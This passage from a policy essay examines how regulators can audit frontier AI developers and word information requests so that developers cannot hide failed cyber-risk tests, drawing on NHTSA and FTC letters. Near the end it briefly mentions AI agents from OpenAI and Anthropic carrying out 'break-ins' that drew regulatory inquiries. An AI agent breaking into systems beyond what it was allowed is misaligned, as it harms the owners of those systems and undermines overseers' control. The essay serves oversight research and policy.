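The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a narrow right for developers to remove sensitive information. They also suggest that evaluators report serious unresolved problems to the company's board and, if that fails, to the government.

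One option they mention would undo much of this. An agreement could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings, to limit the risk to its reputation. The developer could then host several assessments and let the public see only the flattering ones. If companies want such a clause, they should at least have to announce each assessment when it starts, so that the public can tell when a report is missing.

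Charnock and colleagues also suggest protecting trade secrets by keeping evaluators physically away from work unrelated to the assessment. This is reasonable, but it limits what regulators can learn. Employees may tell on-site evaluators about concerns they haven't raised with management, and evaluators who meet fewer employees will hear fewer of these concerns.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026). The agreement carries out part of the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so at first the auditors may have no common standard to apply.

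Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law's safety framework requirements, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Such an audit may show that a company ran the tests it promised without showing that it reported all the results.

Under both the accord and the Illinois law, developers hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the usual system. Gujarat's auditors needed a licence from the regulator, which they could lose for false reports, and could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. These rules didn't prevent widespread false reporting, so licensing or rotation rules probably won't be enough for AI auditors either. Repeat checks by someone with no business at stake would help, and the regulator could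 introduce them without changing who hires the auditor.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also requires developers that sign it to use qualified independent evaluators. But the European Commission can demand access to a model and choose its own tests, which makes it less dependent on auditors that developers hire. The open letter that Uuk summarises calls for the EU to verify developers' claims and to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

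The Commission wouldn't have to check everything. Suppose it checked one claim in five at random and fined a developer with a turnover of €20 billion the maximum, €600 million, for every false claim it found. Lying would then pay only if the developer stood to gain more than €150 million from it.

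## What would a well-designed request to an AI developer look like?

A regulator can check an answer only if it contains definite claims, and a developer can usually answer a vague question without making any. In the running example, the developer's model passed four of its ten cyber tests. How much of this the regulator learns depends a lot on how it words its request.

### A weak question and a true reply

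Suppose the regulator writes, "Describe the evaluations you ran for cyber risk and their results." The developer replies:

> Before release, our security team and outside experts tested the model extensively for cyber risk. The model passed three cyber evaluations, covering phishing, malicious code and network intrusion. Its results were in line with those of comparable models. We have since strengthened its safeguards.

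Every sentence is true, but the developer doesn't mention the other seven tests, six of which the model failed. The model's safety filters were on in the three reported tests, though some business customers use the model without them. The two outside experts had three days each, and one told the developer that the tests were too easy. The "comparable models" also help attackers.

The regulator's wording let the developer choose what to report. "Describe" lets the developer decide how much detail to give, and "the evaluations you ran" could mean all of them or just the main ones. The regulator also didn't specify a model version, so the developer chose one.

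### Eight requests instead of one

A better letter starts by defining a test as any attempt to find out whether the model can help with a cyberattack, whoever made the attempt and whatever the developer calls it. Each combination of task set, model version and settings counts as one test. The regulator then makes eight requests:

1. List every version of the model that you tested or gave to customers, with its exact identifier, dates of use and safeguards. Say whether you added or removed anything just for a test.
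2. State how many tests you started, finished, abandoned or planned, and list them all.
3. For each test, give the measure you used and the result that would have worried you. Say when you chose them, when you first saw results, and whether you changed anything afterwards.
4. Give the result of every test. Identify the worst one overall and in each category, and explain it.
5. Give the results separately for each version, including any without safety filters.
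6. Say how hard testers tried to get harmful help from the model, including their hours, tools and attempts per task. Say how you scored refusals.
7. Describe any disagreement among staff or outside testers about the tests or their meaning, and attach the original reports or messages.
8. State what finding would change your conclusion that the model is safe to offer, and tell us within ten days if you learn of one.

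A senior employee signs a statement that the answers are complete, and the regulator says in advance how it will treat unexplained blanks. The next table lists the kinds of framing each request makes harder and the records the regulator could sample to check the answer.

| Request | Framing it makes harder | Records to sample |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and dates | Reporting on a version that few customers use | Release logs and saved copies of the model |
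| Every test, with a count | Picking the best tests, or reading "evaluation" narrowly | Computing logs, test code and outside testers' invoices |
| Measures and thresholds | Switching to a flattering measure after seeing the results | Dated test plans and their edit history |
| Worst result | Averaging, or putting a failure in an appendix | Transcripts of the worst test and a few random ones |
| Results by version | Choosing a flattering comparison | Raw scores for two or three versions |
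| Testers' effort | Vague wording such as "tested extensively" | Contracts, timesheets and logs of attempts |
| Disagreement | Presenting one interpretation as everyone's | Outside testers' own copies of their reports |
| What would change the answer | Interpreting any result as reassuring | Minutes of the meeting that approved the release |

The regulator would now see four passes and six failures, and its confidence in the model's safeguards should be about 2%. The developer could still argue that the six failed tests were faulty, but it would have to do so openly.

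Separate results for each version can show whether a fix worked. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether a software update had stopped Waymo's robotaxis from driving past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for full deployment of the update, which a single total would not have shown. But the count doesn't prove that the update failed, because the cars may have driven much further after it than before. A regulator therefore needs the number of attempts for each version as well as the number of failures.

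The testers' effort matters because a model that resists one attempt may not resist many. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Refusals can also change a score a lot. Suppose engineers give a model 100 hacking tasks to find out what it can do, and it completes 30, tries and fails at 30, and refuses 40. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures, 50% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), OpenAI counted refusals as successes for GPT-6 Astra. This is the cautious choice in a test of capability, because it assumes the model could have done the tasks it refused. In a test of safeguards, like those in the running example, the cautious choice would be to check whether the model still refuses when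 someone rewords the request.

Martino Lena argues that developers make dozens of such judgements and that regulators should specify exactly which ones they want explained. She proposes a public list of these decisions, which the AI Office would maintain and every developer would have to follow. The eight requests cover some of the same decisions for one kind of risk.

### Wording worth copying

Some of the best published examples are NHTSA's letters about Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 requests about whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust limits its cameras' view, and whether it warns the driver in time.

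In its internal documents, Tesla often measured performance in "regressions". NHTSA asked how Tesla defined the word, whether the definition had changed and how to calculate any measure that Tesla used to compare versions. An AI regulator could ask the same about words like "pass" and "critical".

NHTSA also wrote its request so that Tesla couldn't simply answer that it had no data. If Tesla had no figures for how well its cameras detect objects in fog, it had to supply comparable test data. If it had no comparable data either, it had to explain how it expected performance in fog to differ from performance in clear conditions, and why.

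The same letter quotes 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, such as "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla had to say whether each statement matched what engineers had designed the system to do and, separately, whether it matched what the system had done in testing or on the road. An AI regulator could ask the same two questions about the claims in a developer's launch announcement.

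NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), about traffic violations by cars using FSD, asked Tesla about every relevant test it had finished, started or planned. For each, Tesla had to give the dates, methods, measures and findings, and supply drafts as well as final reports. Tesla also had to describe how it had searched for complaints. This matters because a company that searches its records only for "crash" will miss reports that say only "collision".

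NHTSA already had 62 complaints of its own when it sent that letter. A regulator in this position can estimate how complete a company's list is. If the list includes only half of the complaints the regulator knows about, the company has probably missed about half of the others too. But NHTSA told Tesla it would send copies of the complaints, so Tesla could easily have included them all. A regulator that wants to use known cases as a check should withhold some of them from the company.

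The FTC used equally good wording in September 2025, when it ordered companies to report on their companion chatbots, which can simulate a friend or offer emotional support. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* requires a company official to swear to the answers and explain where and why any are incomplete. For each assessment of possible harm, the company has to give the version, the main measures and thresholds, and the safeguards it considered, with its reasons for rejecting any of them.

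The FTC also asked for documents about concerns employees had raised. According to The Washington Times (2025), Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had mentioned reports that companies "might have been warned by their own employees" about the risks to young users.

Two other parts of the order would especially help against selective framing. For figures such as the time people spend with a chatbot, the FTC asked for the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles, so a company can't hide very heavy users in an average. It also asked for all documents the company consulted to prepare its response. In the running example, those documents would probably include the table of ten results from which the developer picked three.

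*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The first of the eight requests likewise asks whether a developer changed anything just for a test.

### Wording that invites narrow answers

*Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), NHTSA's earlier robotaxi letter to Tesla, was much looser. Several of its questions begin with phrases like "Describe Tesla's plans" or "Explain Tesla's approach", which a company can answer by describing its intentions. Tesla hadn't yet launched the service, though, so there were fewer results to ask for. NHTSA also asked for the names of the people who decide whether the system is safe enough.

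Even the better documents contain phrases that leave companies a lot of choice. The narrow answers in this table are invented, and there is no evidence that any company gave them.

| Published wording | Who used it | A narrow but true answer | Tighter wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Documents sufficient to show" | FTC | Three favourable reports out of forty | An index of all forty, from which the regulator chooses |
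| "primary metrics and thresholds" | FTC | The measures that the company now prefers | Every measure, with the date the company adopted it |
| "a representative sample" | FTC | Examples that the company considers typical | A random sample that the regulator draws |
| "Provide the current metrics" | NHTSA, May 2025 | The names of the measures, without any figures | Each measure's definition and its value for every month |
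| "comparisons of system performance, if they exist" | NHTSA, July 2026 | "We have made no such comparisons" | The scores for each version |

Outsiders can't tell whether NHTSA's more careful wording got it fuller answers. Tesla's entire public response to the Cybercab questions was one sentence calling the file confidential, according to Rivers. Reuters' *Tesla wants US to withhold all answers on robotaxi deployment* (2025) reports that Tesla had also wanted all its answers about robotaxi safety kept from the public. When NHTSA sent follow-up questions, Tesla answered during meetings and again claimed that everything was confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

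NHTSA can still read these answers, but nobody outside the agency can contradict them. When General Electric misled the European Commission about its turbines, a third party contradicted it. A regulator that keeps answers confidential therefore has more need to check the facts itself. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) describes a simple attempt to do this, though NHTSA would learn little about rare failures from a few rides.

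### How developers might adapt

A developer that has to report every failure may run fewer tests. In the running example, the informativeness of a full answer falls from 0.87 with ten tests to 0.62 with three. To discourage this, the regulator can require a minimum set of tests and treat a failure that the developer found and fixed more favourably than a test that nobody ran. But the regulator must then choose the tests and keep them up to date, and some developers will run only the required ones.

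Engineers could also try out attacks informally and discuss the results in chat. The broad definition of a test covers this, and the FTC counts chats and work-related messages on employees' own phones as documents. But the regulator would then receive a lot of private conversation, and employees who know this may talk in person instead, which leaves no record.

Splitting tests can be as misleading as leaving them out. Suppose the developer divides each of its four passed tests into three and leaves the six failed tests whole. Its list then shows 12 passes and six failures. A regulator that treated these as 18 independent tests would be 85% confident in the model's safeguards. The regulator can ask when the developer created each set of tasks and how many tasks each set contains, and group related tests itself. This requires technical staff, who will sometimes group tests wrongly.

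A developer might instead send far too much. If ten of 5,000 documents discuss the failures, an official who reads 100 at random has only an 18% chance of finding one or more of them. NHTSA requires Tesla to organise its documents by request and to supply each one's date, authors and edit history. An AI regulator could also require an index that links every document to a test, so its staff could go straight to the documents about failed tests. The developer would need time to build the index, and the regulator would have to check that the developer hadn't filed unfavourable documents under the wrong test.

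A developer's lawyers may claim that some documents are privileged, particularly if the lawyers commissioned the tests. NHTSA requires Tesla to log everything it withholds on these grounds, with the date, subject, sender, recipients and reason. In the United States, privilege generally protects what people tell their lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a regulator should ask for the scores as well as the reports. Disputes over privilege can take months, though, and companies may become less willing to ask lawyers about worrying results.

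Delay helps developers too, because they often replace their models. Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer the Cybercab questions and got about four. In its letters about FSD, NHTSA requires a partial answer by the original deadline even if it grants an extension. Early partial answers may contain more mistakes, so the regulator has to let companies correct them.

The regulator also needs to check that the developer meets its duty to report new findings within ten days. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. An AI regulator could look for similar delays by comparing the dates on a developer's internal incident tickets with the dates of its reports.

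Finally, a developer could train its model on the tests that the regulator is known to ask about. Suppose this raises a poorly safeguarded model's pass rate on those tests from 40% to 80%, so that the regulator can no longer use them to distinguish it from a well-safeguarded model. If the regulator also has ten secret tests of similar difficulty, the model will pass about four of them, and the gap between the two pass rates will suggest that the developer trained it on the known tests. The regulator has to replace secret tests as they leak, which is expensive and makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, so it should keep a few tests unchanged.

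### What does the extra detail cost?

The eight requests would take a large developer a lot of work. If describing one test takes two hours, a list of 1,000 tests would take one person about a year. A small developer with ten tests could write its list in half a week, but the legal review and the signed statement take about as much work however short the list is. The FTC gave companies 45 days to answer 23 requests, and NHTSA gave Tesla 41 days to answer 24. Deadlines like these would be hard for a company without a legal department to meet.

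A regulator can reduce the burden of responding by supplying a spreadsheet to fill in and letting companies refer to earlier answers instead of repeating them. The FTC also encourages companies to propose narrower searches that would still give it what it needs. Exempting small developers altogether would be risky, because a small company can release a dangerous model.

If officials read dangerous transcripts only at the developer's offices to prevent leaks, they will have trouble rereading the evidence or showing it to outside experts. Answers about disagreement also need protection, because a leak could expose employees who criticised their own company. Giving job titles instead of names would often be enough, although a title can identify someone in a small team.

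Companies may also become less open in voluntary dealings with regulators. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. OpenAI and Anthropic later volunteered documents about their agents' break-ins and still got formal requests. Other companies might see little point in volunteering anything, though the AI Office could hardly have accepted documents it considered insufficient.

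Regulators still need some of what companies volunteer. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the break-ins, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Herbosch writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the OpenAI incident was reportable under the Act, but future ones may not be.

A regulator can't count on voluntary access even if it asks for little. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic didn't let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, and a few days later promised to host outside evaluators. Either decision may have been reasonable, but Anthropic made both itself.

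Asking for employees' messages probably threatens candour the most, because people write frankly when they expect only colleagues to read it. A regulator could first ask for formal objections and outside testers' reports, and request private messages only if these conflict with the developer's answer. This approach would miss some informal warnings. The regulator could also ask the outside testers directly. The FTC plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations, according to an Axios story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

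The regulator can send the eight requests in stages. It could start with the versions, the list of tests and the results, which would be enough to reveal the six failures in the running example. But a model can pass every test because nobody tried hard to break it, so the first letter should also include a request about the testers' effort.
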